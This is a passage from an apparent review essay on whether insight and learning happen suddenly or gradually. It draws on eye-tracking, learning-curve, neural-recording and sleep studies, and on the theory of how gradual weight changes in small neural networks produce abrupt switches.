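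The sudden cases look most like restructuring as the Gestalt psychologists described it. In these cases, students' ratings of the crucial verb fell after the first viewing, as though the trick had misled them, and rose sharply later. Whether a solution followed this pattern depended more on the trick than on the student.

However, the division between sudden and incremental is rough. Students made their ratings on a five-inch line, and a rise of two inches or more between viewings counted as sudden. Ratings of 0.3, 2.4 and 4.6 inches would count as sudden, although they climb almost evenly. Students also gave only three ratings after the start of a trick, so a student could have spent most of the time between two viewings working towards the answer without the ratings showing it.

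Eye tracking gives a much finer record. Bilalić and colleagues divided each student's solving time into ten equal parts, while an earlier matchstick study with 24 people, *An eye movement study of insight problem solving*, had used only three. For each part, they calculated the share of time the student spent looking at each symbol in VI = VI + VI, where the plus sign is the crucial one.

At first, everyone looked at the numerals more than three times as much as at the plus and equals signs. Students who failed to solve the puzzle kept doing this. Those who solved it began, on average, to look more at the plus sign a little over halfway through their working time. The two groups' gaze patterns diverged about 25 seconds before the solvers answered.

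Three raters then examined a graph for each of the 26 students who had solved the puzzle without a hint, and a fourth settled disagreements. They judged the shift to be gradual in 14 students (54%) and sudden in seven (27%). Agreement between the raters was good, but the sample is small, so the true share of solvers who shift gradually could plausibly be from about a third to nearly three-quarters.

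Dividing each student's time into tenths also makes the same shift look more sudden in students who took longer. A 25-second shift can fit within one period and look like a step for someone who took 290 seconds, but it covers about four periods and looks gradual for someone who took 60 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues found no sign that solving time affected the average pattern, though a test on 26 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

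The share of sudden patterns was 68% with the circles, 27% with the matchsticks and 14% with the magic tricks. The studies differed in their puzzles, measures and rules for calling a pattern sudden, so these figures don't estimate one underlying rate. But they make it unlikely that all restructuring takes the same course.

Defining insight as abrupt can hide this variety. In *Restructuring processes and Aha! experiences in insight problem solving*, Wiley and Danek (2023) describe insightful solving as cases in which a new interpretation allows an abrupt shift. On that definition, the students who shifted gradually were not solving by insight, and no experiment could show that insight is gradual. In *Obstacles in Investigating the Role of Restructuring in Insightful Problem Solving*, Ash, Cushen and Wiley (2009) had argued that discontinuity is an assumption that needs evidence. That approach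 is more useful here because the dispute is over how often the assumption is true.

### Does gaze follow restructuring or search?

A gradual shift of gaze shows gradual restructuring only if the time people spend looking at the plus sign reflects how far their view of the puzzle has changed. They could instead realise in an instant that the plus sign can change, then spend a growing share of their time trying out changes to it. An eye tracker would record mainly this gradual search rather than the sudden realisation. Bilalić and colleagues themselves suggest that several steps of thinking may follow restructuring.

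Their own experiment gives some reason to take this seriously. After five minutes, the students got a hint that removed one false assumption, and they immediately looked more at the operators. But over the next two minutes, those who went on to solve the puzzle gradually looked more at the plus sign. So gaze can shift gradually towards the crucial symbol after an abrupt change in what the solver knows. However, the hint did not remove the assumption that there is only one equals sign, so part of the restructuring may still have been under way.

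Solvers also looked more and more at the crucial numeral in the companion puzzle, VIII = VI + IV, which supposedly requires no restructuring. The difference between solvers and non-solvers appeared only in the last ten seconds, compared with the last 25 in the harder puzzle. A rising share of attention to the crucial element is thus part of approaching an answer in general. The extra 15 seconds in the harder puzzle might reflect restructuring or just a longer search.

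Gaze data can also make a gradual process look sudden. Someone who has found the answer may look at the plus sign to check their answer before pressing the key, which would add a late spike. A solver can also think about one symbol while looking at another.

Looking in the right place may also help produce the idea. *Eye Movements and Problem Solving* concerns a problem in which lasers must destroy a tumour without harming the surrounding tissue. People who solved it tended to look at a particular part of the diagram, and when the researchers highlighted that part for other people, more of them solved it. If attention helps cause restructuring, a gradual change in gaze could come before a sudden change in understanding.

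A better test would make the solver's current view of the problem visible. *Spontaneous mental restructuring in the Connections game* partly does this with a word game. Players receive sixteen words one at a time and sort them into four categories, and the order of the words encourages plausible but wrong groups. The experimenter can see when a player breaks up a wrong group, and doesn't have to infer it from glances. But a player may doubt a group for some time before moving a word out of it.

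### Whether the feeling matches the process

If a solution feels sudden because restructuring was fast, people with abrupt patterns should report stronger feelings of suddenness than people with gradual patterns. The four studies that compared the two have conflicting results.

| Study | What solvers reported | Did the feeling match the tracked pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and her colleagues | Which of four descriptions fitted the solution, mainly by suddenness and awareness | No |
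| Cushen and Wiley | Surprise and sudden realisation, treated together | No |
| Danek and colleagues | Strength of the Aha, explained as sudden and confident | Yes |
| Bilalić and colleagues | Suddenness, surprise, pleasure and certainty separately | Partly |

Bilalić and colleagues found that the earlier solvers began to look at the plus sign, the less sudden and less surprising they found the solution. Pleasure and certainty showed no such link. The result for suddenness was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The test also appears to have covered about 40 solvers, but only 26 needed no hint. Hints might account for some of the link, because telling people that the operators can change would make them look at the plus sign earlier and could also make the answer feel less sudden.

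Among the 26 students who solved the puzzle unaided, those with sudden patterns rated their solutions as more sudden than those with gradual patterns. The difference was fairly large but uncertain (p = 0.06), and the two groups were equally surprised. This is some evidence that people can sense how their solution developed, but it is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that solvers can report it accurately.

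The wording of the question probably explains part of the disagreement. Danek and colleagues told students to think of a light bulb that comes on all at once rather than slowly brightening, so their Aha ratings largely measured suddenness. Cushen and Wiley's question included surprise, which was only weakly related to the overall Aha rating in the magic-trick data. They also used a single puzzle, which made a moderate link harder to detect.

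Bilalić and colleagues favour another explanation, based on timing. They build on Ohlsson's idea that a solution feels sudden when little work remains after restructuring. Matchstick solvers may spend a minute or almost no time on the plus sign before they find the answer, a difference large enough to notice. Most of the anagrams in the study by Ellis and her colleagues took only a few seconds to solve. When solutions come so quickly, gradual and sudden approaches may feel alike.

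Under this explanation, a match between feeling and gaze might mean that solvers sense how long they searched after restructuring, rather than how fast they restructured. For the magic tricks, solutions with flat ratings received Aha scores about as high as those with sudden rises. If the students with flat ratings understood the trick at the first viewing, as seems likely, they had an Aha without a recorded change of mind, like the students in Wiley and Miller's experiment whose first move was already right. A short search or an easy answer could make a solution feel sudden, even if the change behind it took many seconds.

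## Abrupt steps in learning curves and in brain activity

Someone learning a list of word pairs or a rule for getting food makes dozens or hundreds of responses, so researchers can plot each learner's accuracy trial by trial instead of inferring progress from glances or ratings. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether these learning curves rise in steps or gradually.

### Learning a pair all at once or little by little

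In 1957 the psychologist Irvin Rock asked whether people gain anything from studying a pair of items that they then fail to recall. One group studied the same list of pairs until they got every pair right. For a second group, Rock substituted a new pair for each one that a person failed to recall, as Roediger and Arnold recount in *The one-trial learning controversy and its aftermath*.

Both groups needed about the same number of trials. If learning were incremental, with each study trial strengthening a pair a little, the second group should have been slower, because Rock kept taking away pairs it had partly learned. Rock concluded that learning a pair is all-or-none, so a study trial either teaches the pair completely or has no effect.

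Underwood, Rehula and Keppel examined the main weakness of this argument in 1962. People tend to forget the hard pairs, so replacing forgotten pairs gave the second group an easier list. This could have made up for the partial learning the group lost.

William Estes had people study pairs once and then tested them twice without further study. If they missed a pair on the first test, they seldom got it right on the second. On the incremental view, however, the single study trial should have strengthened every pair. But the pairs people missed were probably the ones they found hard, so this experiment has the same problem as Rock's.

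Gordon Bower turned the all-or-none idea into a model with exact predictions. Each pair starts out unlearned, and the person guesses, with probability $g$ of being right. Every study trial has the same probability $c$ of making the pair learned, after which the person always gets it right. If the first test comes before any study, the probability of an error on test $n$ is

$$(1-g)(1-c)^{n-1}.$$

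With two possible answers ($g = 0.5$) and $c = 0.3$, Bower's model predicts errors on 50% of pairs on the first test, 35% on the second and 24.5% on the third. An incremental model in which each study trial cuts the chance of an error on every pair by 30% predicts the same figures, so we can't tell the models apart from the average curve. But in Bower's model the person is guessing until the last error on each pair, so accuracy before that error stays at 50%, whereas in the incremental model it climbs. In Bower's data, accuracy before the last error was close to flat.

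According to Roediger and Arnold, the controversy dominated research on verbal learning for eight years and then mostly subsided. The two positions are less opposed than they look. If learning one pair takes ten small associations, and each forms in a single step, overall learning will be hard to distinguish from gradual improvement.

### Steps in the curves of single animals

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam revived the question in 2004 with data from conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts something such as food. They reanalysed many experiments one animal at a time. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* summarises their work as showing that abrupt steps in performance were the rule rather than the exception. The mice in the labyrinth also improved quickly, each at a different time, as they learned their way to water.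 At least half of them abruptly changed how they got there.

Other animals don't fit this pattern so well. Justin Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats that were learning to approach a food tray. The rats often didn't respond for a while, and then their responses increased fairly gradually. Each rat's record fit equally well with a model in which learning starts at once but the rat responds only after its learning passes a threshold.

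For illustration, suppose the strength of learning after $n$ trials is $1 - e^{-0.02n}$, and the rat starts responding when strength passes 0.5. The rat then doesn't respond for about 35 trials, although it learned more on the first trial than on any later one. If its response rate depends on how far strength exceeds the threshold, responding starts at a definite trial and then climbs slowly. If it responds at its full rate as soon as strength passes the threshold, the same learning produces a step.

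### Estimating a change point from right and wrong answers

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it reveals little about the learner's accuracy at that moment. To find a step, researchers look for the trial that best divides the record into two stretches with different accuracies. Here are 20 invented answers, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1

Overall accuracy is 70%. If each answer scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, a running total of the scores minus 0.7 falls while the learner is doing worse than average and rises while they are doing better. The total is lowest, at −2.0, after trial 10, so that is the estimated change point. Accuracy is 50% before it and 90% after. But the total had already fallen to −1.9 after trial 7, and the answers are only about 1.2 times as probable with a change after trial 10 as with one after trial 7. The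 estimate could therefore easily be three trials out.

The search also returns a best trial for learners who never had a step. *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes* describes a similar search in rats. It picks the trial where the rate of earning rewards increased most, but a rat that improved evenly would have such a trial too. To show that a step occurred, researchers have to compare a step with a gradual rise.

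When the rise is short, it is very hard to tell a gradual improvement from a step using one learner's answers. If someone's true accuracy climbs evenly from 50% to 90% over ten trials, their ten answers will on average favour a gradual rise over a step midway through by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. More trials before and after the rise help to estimate the 50% and 90% levels, but give no information about how accuracy changed between them.

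*Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* reports individual curves for 20 rodents. Most of the rises in accuracy took 10 to 20 trials, and a few took little more than one. However, the method estimated accuracy from 19 trials at a time, which can spread a one-trial step over many trials, so some of the longer rises may have been shorter than they look.

Another technique, the backward learning curve, lines learners up at the moment they reach a set standard and averages their scores backwards from there. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* shows with simulated learners that this recovers sudden learning that an ordinary average hides. The technique can also exaggerate jumps. Someone with a constant accuracy of 75% will sometimes get 10 out of 12 right by luck, and if that is the standard, their score must rise on the block where they first meet it. *One Giant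 Leap for Categorizers* reduces this problem by requiring a long run above the standard.

### Children who used a shortcut before they could report it

Solution times can also reveal a new strategy that the learner doesn't mention. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave German second graders sums such as 27 + 8 − 8 once a week for eight weeks. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the last two numbers cancel. After each sum, the children explained how they had solved it.

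Siegler and Stern followed the 31 of 39 children who did not use the shortcut in the first session. They recorded a shortcut when a child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating. They classed it as conscious if the child said they had not calculated, and as unconscious if the child claimed to have added and subtracted, on the grounds that nobody of that age could do the arithmetic so fast.

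Siegler (2006) reports in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* that almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. They averaged 12 seconds on the three sums before their first unconscious shortcut and took less than 3 seconds on the sum where they first used it. Most could report the shortcut within five more sums. Some children had a run of sessions containing only sums that the shortcut solves. Among these children, 80% of the answers just before the first conscious shortcut were unconscious shortcuts, compared with 9% over the whole experiment.

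This is the clearest case of behaviour changing before awareness. It doesn't depend on the children remembering events from long before, and they must have had the words to describe the trick, because they described it a few sums later. They may have noticed the trick but said they had calculated because children are supposed to calculate in arithmetic. That explanation would have to explain why nearly all of them stopped saying they had calculated almost at once.

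The suddenness of the change is less certain than its order. A solution counted as a shortcut only if it took under four seconds, so part of the drop from 12 seconds follows from the definition. Most children also went through a halfway stage: they added the first two numbers, often on their fingers, and then put down all the extra fingers at once instead of subtracting. The new strategy was also not secure at first. A week after discovering it, fewer than 35% of the children in the shortcut-only sessions used it on each of the first four sums, though more than 90% were using it again by the end of the session.

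Siegler and a colleague, Araya, built a computer simulation that reproduces this sequence. As the simulated child practises, its attention drifts towards the last two numbers and the shortcut gradually gains strength, until the shortcut stops the usual calculation before it starts. The simulation can report a strategy only when a separate quantity, which grows as the strategy is used, passes a threshold. All 50 runs found the conscious shortcut, and 81% also produced the unconscious one. Solution times fell suddenly even though everything driving them changed slowly. Because Siegler and Araya designed the simulation to match the children, it shows only that slow changes could have produced the children's pattern.

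People sometimes start using a regularity only once they notice it. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, people worked on number problems with a hidden rule that gives the answer early. Those who found the rule then took 4 seconds instead of 13, and the researchers found no sign that they had any unreported knowledge of it earlier.

### Brain activity just before a reported insight

In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004) had people solve word puzzles and say after each correct solution whether it had come by insight. Brain scans that track blood flow showed more activity in part of the right temporal lobe, above the ear, for insight solutions than for other solutions. The same region was active when people first started on a puzzle, so its activity is not limited to the moment of solution.

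Blood flow lags behind brain activity by seconds, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Before insight solutions, they found a burst of fast waves, at about 39 cycles per second, over the right temporal lobe. The burst began 300 milliseconds before the person pressed a button and ended 20 milliseconds before the press. Slower waves had increased further back on the head about a second earlier. *Deconstructing Insight*, a later study, reports these timings and compares the solutions people rated most and least sudden. It also found more fast waves before sudden solutions, but towards the back of the head and starting up to 1.5 seconds before the response. It found no change in the slower waves.

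A burst so close to the button press probably marks the moment the answer reaches awareness, or the reaction to it. It doesn't show how the brain found the answer or how long that took. Both studies also sorted solutions by what people reported, so ease or pleasure could have produced the difference. Stimulating the region might show whether it helps cause insights, but the results conflict. *Illumination Onset* (2026) cites an experiment in which rhythmic stimulation over the right temporal lobe increased insight solutions to verbal problems, whereas *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports no significant effect from a steady current.

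### Frontal activity before a change of strategy

Electrodes in an animal's brain can record many single cells over a whole session. In *Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions*, Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues (2010) recorded from the frontal cortex of rats that had to find a new rule by trial and error. The pattern of activity across the cells changed abruptly near the point where a rat settled on the rule. Some analysis methods assume that activity jumps between distinct states, so they might show a jump that didn't happen. But *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* lists several studies that found abrupt changes with different techniques.

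Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, asked whether frontal activity changes before behaviour does. Rats ran laps of a maze, and the researchers compared the pattern of activity on each lap with that on every other lap. The pattern stayed similar from lap to lap for a long stretch, then changed abruptly.

In the first task, three rats got food for turning left, turning right or alternating, and the rule changed halfway through. Frontal activity changed after the old choice stopped earning food but before the rats changed their choices. However, the rats usually adapted within about two laps, so there was little time for one change to precede the other.

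In the second task, three other rats chose between one pellet after a second and three pellets after a delay, which became longer or shorter depending on their choices. They typically favoured one side until the delay suited them, then alternated to keep it constant. They got no signal to switch. In one session, the frontal pattern changed around lap 26 and the choices changed around lap 31. Across all sessions, the frontal change again tended to come several laps earlier. Powell and Redish compared only laps along the same path, so differences in movement are unlikely to explain the early frontal change. Just before they switched, the rats paused more often at the junction and looked both ways, as if undecided.

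Frontal activity doesn't always jump. *Rapid Association Learning in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex in the Absence of Behavioral Reversals* (Cromer, Machon and Miller, 2010) describes earlier experiments from the same laboratory, in which frontal activity changed gradually while monkeys slowly learned arbitrary associations. One reason for the difference may be that Powell and Redish's rats were returning to strategies they already knew, while the monkeys were learning something new.

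*Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts* (Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues, 2015) used a task much like the one with coloured dots. Thirty-six people in a scanner pressed a left or right button depending on which corner of a frame was closest to a patch of small squares. After about ten minutes, the colour of the squares also began to indicate the correct button. On some trials the patch sat exactly in the centre, so anyone who consistently answered by colour on those trials must have been using it. Eleven people switched to colour, each of them abruptly. Another 16% said afterwards that they had noticed the rule but not used it, so awareness can also change without a jump in behaviour.

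The researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether the squares were red or green. It could do this throughout the experiment using activity in the visual cortex. It could do so using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, only in the last five minutes or so before a person switched. People said they had discovered the rule at about the time they switched. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped nine people just after they had switched, and three said they had noticed the rule only because they had already begun to follow it.

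About two and a half minutes before the switch, the strength of the colour signal separated the people who switched from those who didn't with 73% accuracy. Guessing that nobody would switch would have been right for 69% of them, so the signal is better evidence that the groups differed than of what any one person would do. The analysis also pooled activity over minutes, so it can't show whether the signal appeared suddenly or built up gradually. Schuck and colleagues point out that their task doesn't pose a classic problem and so doesn't directly address Aha moments.

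### Restructuring, memory and sleep

In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) came closer to measuring restructuring in the brain. They scanned 31 people who were trying to recognise objects in stark black-and-white pictures, which look like meaningless blotches until the object emerges. For each picture, they compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after the picture appeared with the pattern when the person pressed a button to signal a solution.

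In two visual areas, the two patterns differed more when people rated a correct solution as more sudden, certain and pleasant. The later pattern also reflected the object's identity better, judging by its match with two artificial networks, one trained on pictures and one on text. The effects were small but consistent. Five days later, the odds of remembering a solution were about twice as high after a strong insight as after a weak one.

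This is good evidence that stronger insights go with a larger change in how the brain represents a picture. But we can't learn much from it about how quickly that change happens, because the researchers compared only two moments. The activity that accompanied the feeling of insight was linked to certainty in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and to certainty and pleasure in the amygdala, but not to suddenness in either region.

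If the brain uses rest to reorganise what it has learned, sleep might lead to a later insight, but the evidence is mixed. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) reports that a night's sleep tripled the share of people who found a hidden rule in number problems, from a base rate of about 20%. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, 83% of people who entered only the lightest stage of sleep, N1, during a 20-minute rest later found the rule, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached the deeper stage N2. The discovery came on average 94 problems after the rest.

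In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) tried to confirm this with the coloured dots. They predicted that N1 would help and N2 would not. Among the 68 people in the analysis, 24 of the 28 who reached N2 later discovered the colour rule (86%), compared with 14 of the 22 who reached only N1 (64%) and 10 of the 18 who stayed awake (56%). The advantage of N2 over staying awake was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but it contradicted their prediction. The researchers also couldn't assign people to a stage of sleep, so those who reached N2 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

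Sleep had no detectable effect on when people made the discovery or how abruptly their accuracy rose. If N2 does help, it seems to make a jump more likely without changing its shape. Löwe and colleagues suggest that sleep prepares the brain for new learning by weakening connections throughout it, but they measured electrical activity, not the strength of connections.

### Why fast activity can come from slow connections

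An animal stores what it has learned largely in the connections between its brain cells, while recordings measure the cells' activity. Connections and activity can change at very different speeds. In a simple example, two groups of cells each promote one strategy, and the group with the stronger input silences the other. The old strategy's group receives an input of 1.00. The new one's input starts at 0.905 and grows by 0.01 per trial as its connections strengthen. The old group stays fully active and the new one silent for nine trials. On the tenth, the new group's input reaches 1.005 and the pattern reverses completely. An electrode would record an abrupt change, although that trial altered the connections no more than any other.

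Brain activity can also switch without any change in the connections between neurons. A rat that already knows how to alternate needs only a reason to start, such as not getting food. The abrupt patterns in Powell and Redish's rats may therefore mean that the rats selected an old strategy rather than learned a new one. Researchers would have to measure the connections before and after the switch to tell which happened, and none of these experiments did.

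Recordings also don't settle where in the brain a change begins. The visual cortex carried colour information throughout the experiment by Schuck and colleagues, so the early signal in the frontal cortex probably reflects a new use for that information rather than its first appearance. *Ventral Tegmental Area Dopamine Neural Activity Switches Simultaneously with Rule Representations* reports that when the rule changes, activity in rats' dopamine-releasing cells, which are involved in learning from reward, switches at the same time as activity in the frontal cortex and hippocampus. The first change researchers detect may only be the first in the regions they chose to record.

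## How gradual weight changes produce a sudden switch

In an artificial network, researchers can check whether slowly changing connections produce an abrupt switch, which they couldn't do in the brains of those rats and monkeys. If the network is small enough, they can work out the whole course of learning in a few lines of algebra.

### Two weights that multiply each other

A network with one weight learns fastest at the start, when its error is largest. A second weight in sequence changes this. Let the input be 1, and let it pass through a weight $w$ and then a weight $g$, so that the output is the product $u = gw$. Training should bring $u$ to a target $s$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(s-gw)^2$ and very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

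$$\frac{dw}{dt} = g(s-u), \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = w(s-u).$$

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight. While $g$ is close to zero, a change in $w$ hardly alters the output, so training hardly changes $w$. The same is true the other way round. For the output itself, the product rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = g\frac{dw}{dt} + w\frac{dg}{dt} = (g^2+w^2)(s-u).$$

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so $g^2$ and $w^2$ both equal $u$, and

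$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

The output changes slowly at first because $u$ is small, fastest when it is halfway to the target, and slowly again at the end because $s-u$ is small. The result is an S-shaped curve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation and the time it takes to get from $u_0$ to $u_1$:

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u_1(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_1)}.$$

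Suppose the target is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, so that $u$ starts at 0.0001.

| Time | Output $u$ | $\log_{10} u$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | −4.0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | −3.1 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.005 | −2.3 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | −1.4 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.23 | −0.6 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.69 | −0.2 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.002 |

The output takes about 3.5 time units to reach 10% of the target, then only 2.2 more to reach 90%. With a learning rate of 0.001, one time unit is 1,000 updates, and even at the steepest point a single update changes the output by only 0.0005.

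The network seems stuck for the first three units, since its loss falls by less than 8%. But $u$ grows about sevenfold in each of those units, so a plot of $\log u$ is almost a straight line. An observer could use that line to estimate when the rise would come, even while the network's answers alone suggested an impasse.

Starting at 0.00000001 instead lengthens the wait to about 8.1 units, but the rise still takes 2.2. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) point out in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that the transition can be arbitrarily sharp if the starting weights are small enough. But it is sharp only relative to the wait. The one-weight network with the same target and learning rate also takes 2.2 units to go from 10% to 90%, but it reaches 10% almost at once. In this example the second weight adds a long flat stretch before the rise without speeding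 up the rise itself, which makes the same rise look like a jump on a graph of the whole run.

If both weights are exactly zero, neither changes, even though the network is as wrong as before. This point is called a saddle. The loss is flat there but falls in some directions, so a small push is enough to start the weights changing. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that noise helps training leave most saddles efficiently, but that time spent near them can still make up most of a training run.

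The wait also depends on both weights being small. If $w$ starts at 1 and $g$ at 0, the output still starts at zero, but it rises immediately because $g^2+w^2$ is already 1. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that, for whole layers of weights, learning follows an S-curve when the layers start balanced and approaches an exponential curve, with no flat stretch, when one layer starts much larger than the other.

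### Learning in stages

Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies and adds. A task breaks down into separate patterns that link inputs to outputs, each with a strength $s$. Under simplifying assumptions, the network learns each pattern along its own S-curve and learns the stronger ones first. Suppose one pattern has strength 1 and another 0.5, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.0001. The stronger pattern reaches 90% of its target after 5.7 time units, when the weaker is still below 6% of its own. The loss therefore drops, levels off for a while and drops again, although the training procedure never changes.

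Saxe and colleagues (2018) apply this to a few facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the facts than the difference between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. Until it learns the second difference, it treats the canary and the salmon much alike, and its prediction that a salmon can fly rises before it falls. A one-layer network never makes this kind of error. Saxe and colleagues compare the deeper network to children, who learn broad categories before narrow ones and sometimes believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones.

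*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) compares adults with networks that also got feedback after every trial. Both learned in a similar order, classifying items that followed a rule before they learned the exceptions. The networks passed 60% accuracy after a median of 48 trials on the rule and 144 on the exceptions.

Most useful networks are not linear, so the theory may not fully apply to them. In one test, Saxe and colleagues found that their curves roughly matched the learning of a nonlinear network, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Later work found plateaus with related causes. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes networks whose units start out nearly interchangeable, with a plateau that ends once small initial differences between the units have grown exponentially. *A Theory of Saddle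 Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) analyses the initial wait in deeper networks, where a product of many small factors weakens the training signal further. It also lists evidence of staged learning in several common designs, including the attention layers that language models use. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) adds that networks tend to learn smooth patterns before finely varying ones, a similar ordering.

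There are proofs for only some of these observations. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) cites proofs of plateaus and sharp drops for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data. It describes the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

### People and networks on the same task

Löwe and colleagues built this kind of multiplication into their networks for the coloured-dot task. People in their experiment saw a cloud of 200 orange or purple dots for two seconds, then pressed one of two keys, each assigned to two of four diagonal directions. Between 5% and 45% of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. A happy or sad face showed people whether they were right. For 400 trials the colour was random. After that, each colour always matched one key, but nobody told the participants about the change.

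When only 5% or 10% of the dots moved together, people were right about 60% of the time, and they did not improve before colour became useful. A large later improvement on these trials must therefore have come from using colour. The researchers excluded 96 other people who judged even the easier displays too inaccurately, so the results describe people who were fairly good at the original strategy.

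The researchers fitted an S-curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials to decide who had switched abruptly. They counted a switch as abrupt if the curve was steeper than any in a control group of 20 people for whom colour never became useful. Of the 49 people who switched abruptly, 39 (79.6%) said afterwards that they had used colour. Of the other 50, 18 also said they had used it, and some of them may have started using it gradually.

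Each of the 99 networks had an input for motion, $x_m$, and one for colour, $x_c$. Each input passed through a weight $w$ and a second adjustable number $g$, which the researchers call a gate. The network's answer was the sign of

$$o = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise. The right answer $y$ was either 1 or −1, and the loss was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(o-y)^2 + \lambda\left(|g_m| + |g_c|\right).$$

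The second term is a penalty that makes it costly to keep a gate open. It pushes every gate towards zero with the same force, set by $\lambda = 0.07$, however small the gate already is. After each trial, the colour weight and gate changed by

$$\Delta w_c = \alpha x_c g_c (y-o) + \xi_w, \qquad \Delta g_c = \alpha x_c w_c (y-o) - \alpha\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(g_c) + \xi_g,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, 0.6, and the $\xi$ terms are fresh random noise. Without the penalty and the noise, these are the equations for two weights in a row. All weights and gates started at 0.01, as in the table above.

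The researchers paired each network with one person and adjusted its motion input until the network was about as accurate as that person. They then trained it through the same phases, after a longer warm-up.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched abruptly | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
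| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

The delays varied widely among both people and networks. The shares that switched are not quite comparable, because the networks had to beat the steepest of 99 controls, while the people had to beat the steepest of 20. The steepest of a larger group will usually be steeper, so the test was probably stricter for the networks.

A network paired with a person who switched was no more likely to switch than any other network. So neither the order of the trials nor skill at judging motion explains which networks switched.

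### Why only some networks switched

The networks that would later switch already differed from the others on the first trial on which colour was useful. Their colour weights averaged 1.2 in size, against 0.4 in the rest. But their colour gates were no more open, so the larger weights had almost no effect on their answers. The colour gates averaged 0.002 at that point (Löwe, 2024, *Insight under the learning lens*). With a weight of 1.2 and the usual colour input of 0.22, colour contributed about 0.0005 to the output, a hundredth of the typical size of the noise $\eta$.

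The weight still mattered because it is part of the gate's update. Leaving out noise, the gate can open only if $x_c w_c(y-o)$ exceeds the penalty of 0.07. With a weight of 1.2, the output has to fall short of the right answer by more than about 0.27, compared with about 0.8 for a weight of 0.4. A network that got a good part of its answers from motion could easily have a shortfall of 0.27, but could reach 0.8 only on hard trials.

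Once the gate begins to open, the colour weight gets a stronger push, which gives the gate a stronger push. This is the same growth as in the two-weight example. In the networks that switched, the colour gate averaged 0.2 around the switch and 0.7 at the end. In the others it was only 0.07 at the end.

The jump is even steeper because only the sign of the network's output counts, so colour has to outweigh the noise but doesn't have to supply the whole target. Suppose that the target is 1, motion contributes nothing and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A colour contribution of 0.01 then gives 54% correct answers, 0.1 gives 84% and 0.2 gives 98%. Accuracy is therefore nearly perfect before most of the growth in the colour contribution has happened.

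Löwe and colleagues tested the role of the weights directly. They trained 99 new networks, set the weights to the average sizes found in the networks that had switched, and left the gates alone. The share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. This is much better evidence than the original difference, because it shows that larger weights help cause the switch. They aren't enough by themselves, since almost 30% of the new networks still didn't switch.

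The researchers call what the larger weights held "silent knowledge". The name fits the period after colour became useful, when the later switchers began adjusting their colour gates within five trials, long before their answers improved. It doesn't fit the weights they had at the start of that period, because colour had been random until then and there was nothing to know about it. While a gate is almost shut, the update to its weight is nearly all noise, so the weight drifts. Over the 800 earlier trials, unopposed noise of the size they used would move a weight about 1.1 from its starting point on average, not far from the 0.8 that the colour weights averaged across all the networks. The later switchers had larger weights by luck, and these helped them learn about colour only once it became useful.

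Without noise in the updates, no network switched, because a colour weight that stayed near 0.01 could never push its gate hard enough to overcome the penalty. Adding noise only to the colour weight and gate produced switches, but adding it only to the motion weight and gate did not.

The form of the penalty mattered just as much. Löwe also tried a penalty that weakens as a gate closes, so that the push on a gate of 0.01 is 0.0007 instead of 0.07. Small gates could then open easily, and 96% of the networks switched, after about 100 trials on average. With no penalty, 99% came to use colour, after about 70 trials and less abruptly. Only the constant push produced both the wide range of delays and the split between networks that switched and networks that didn't.

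### Could people learn this way?

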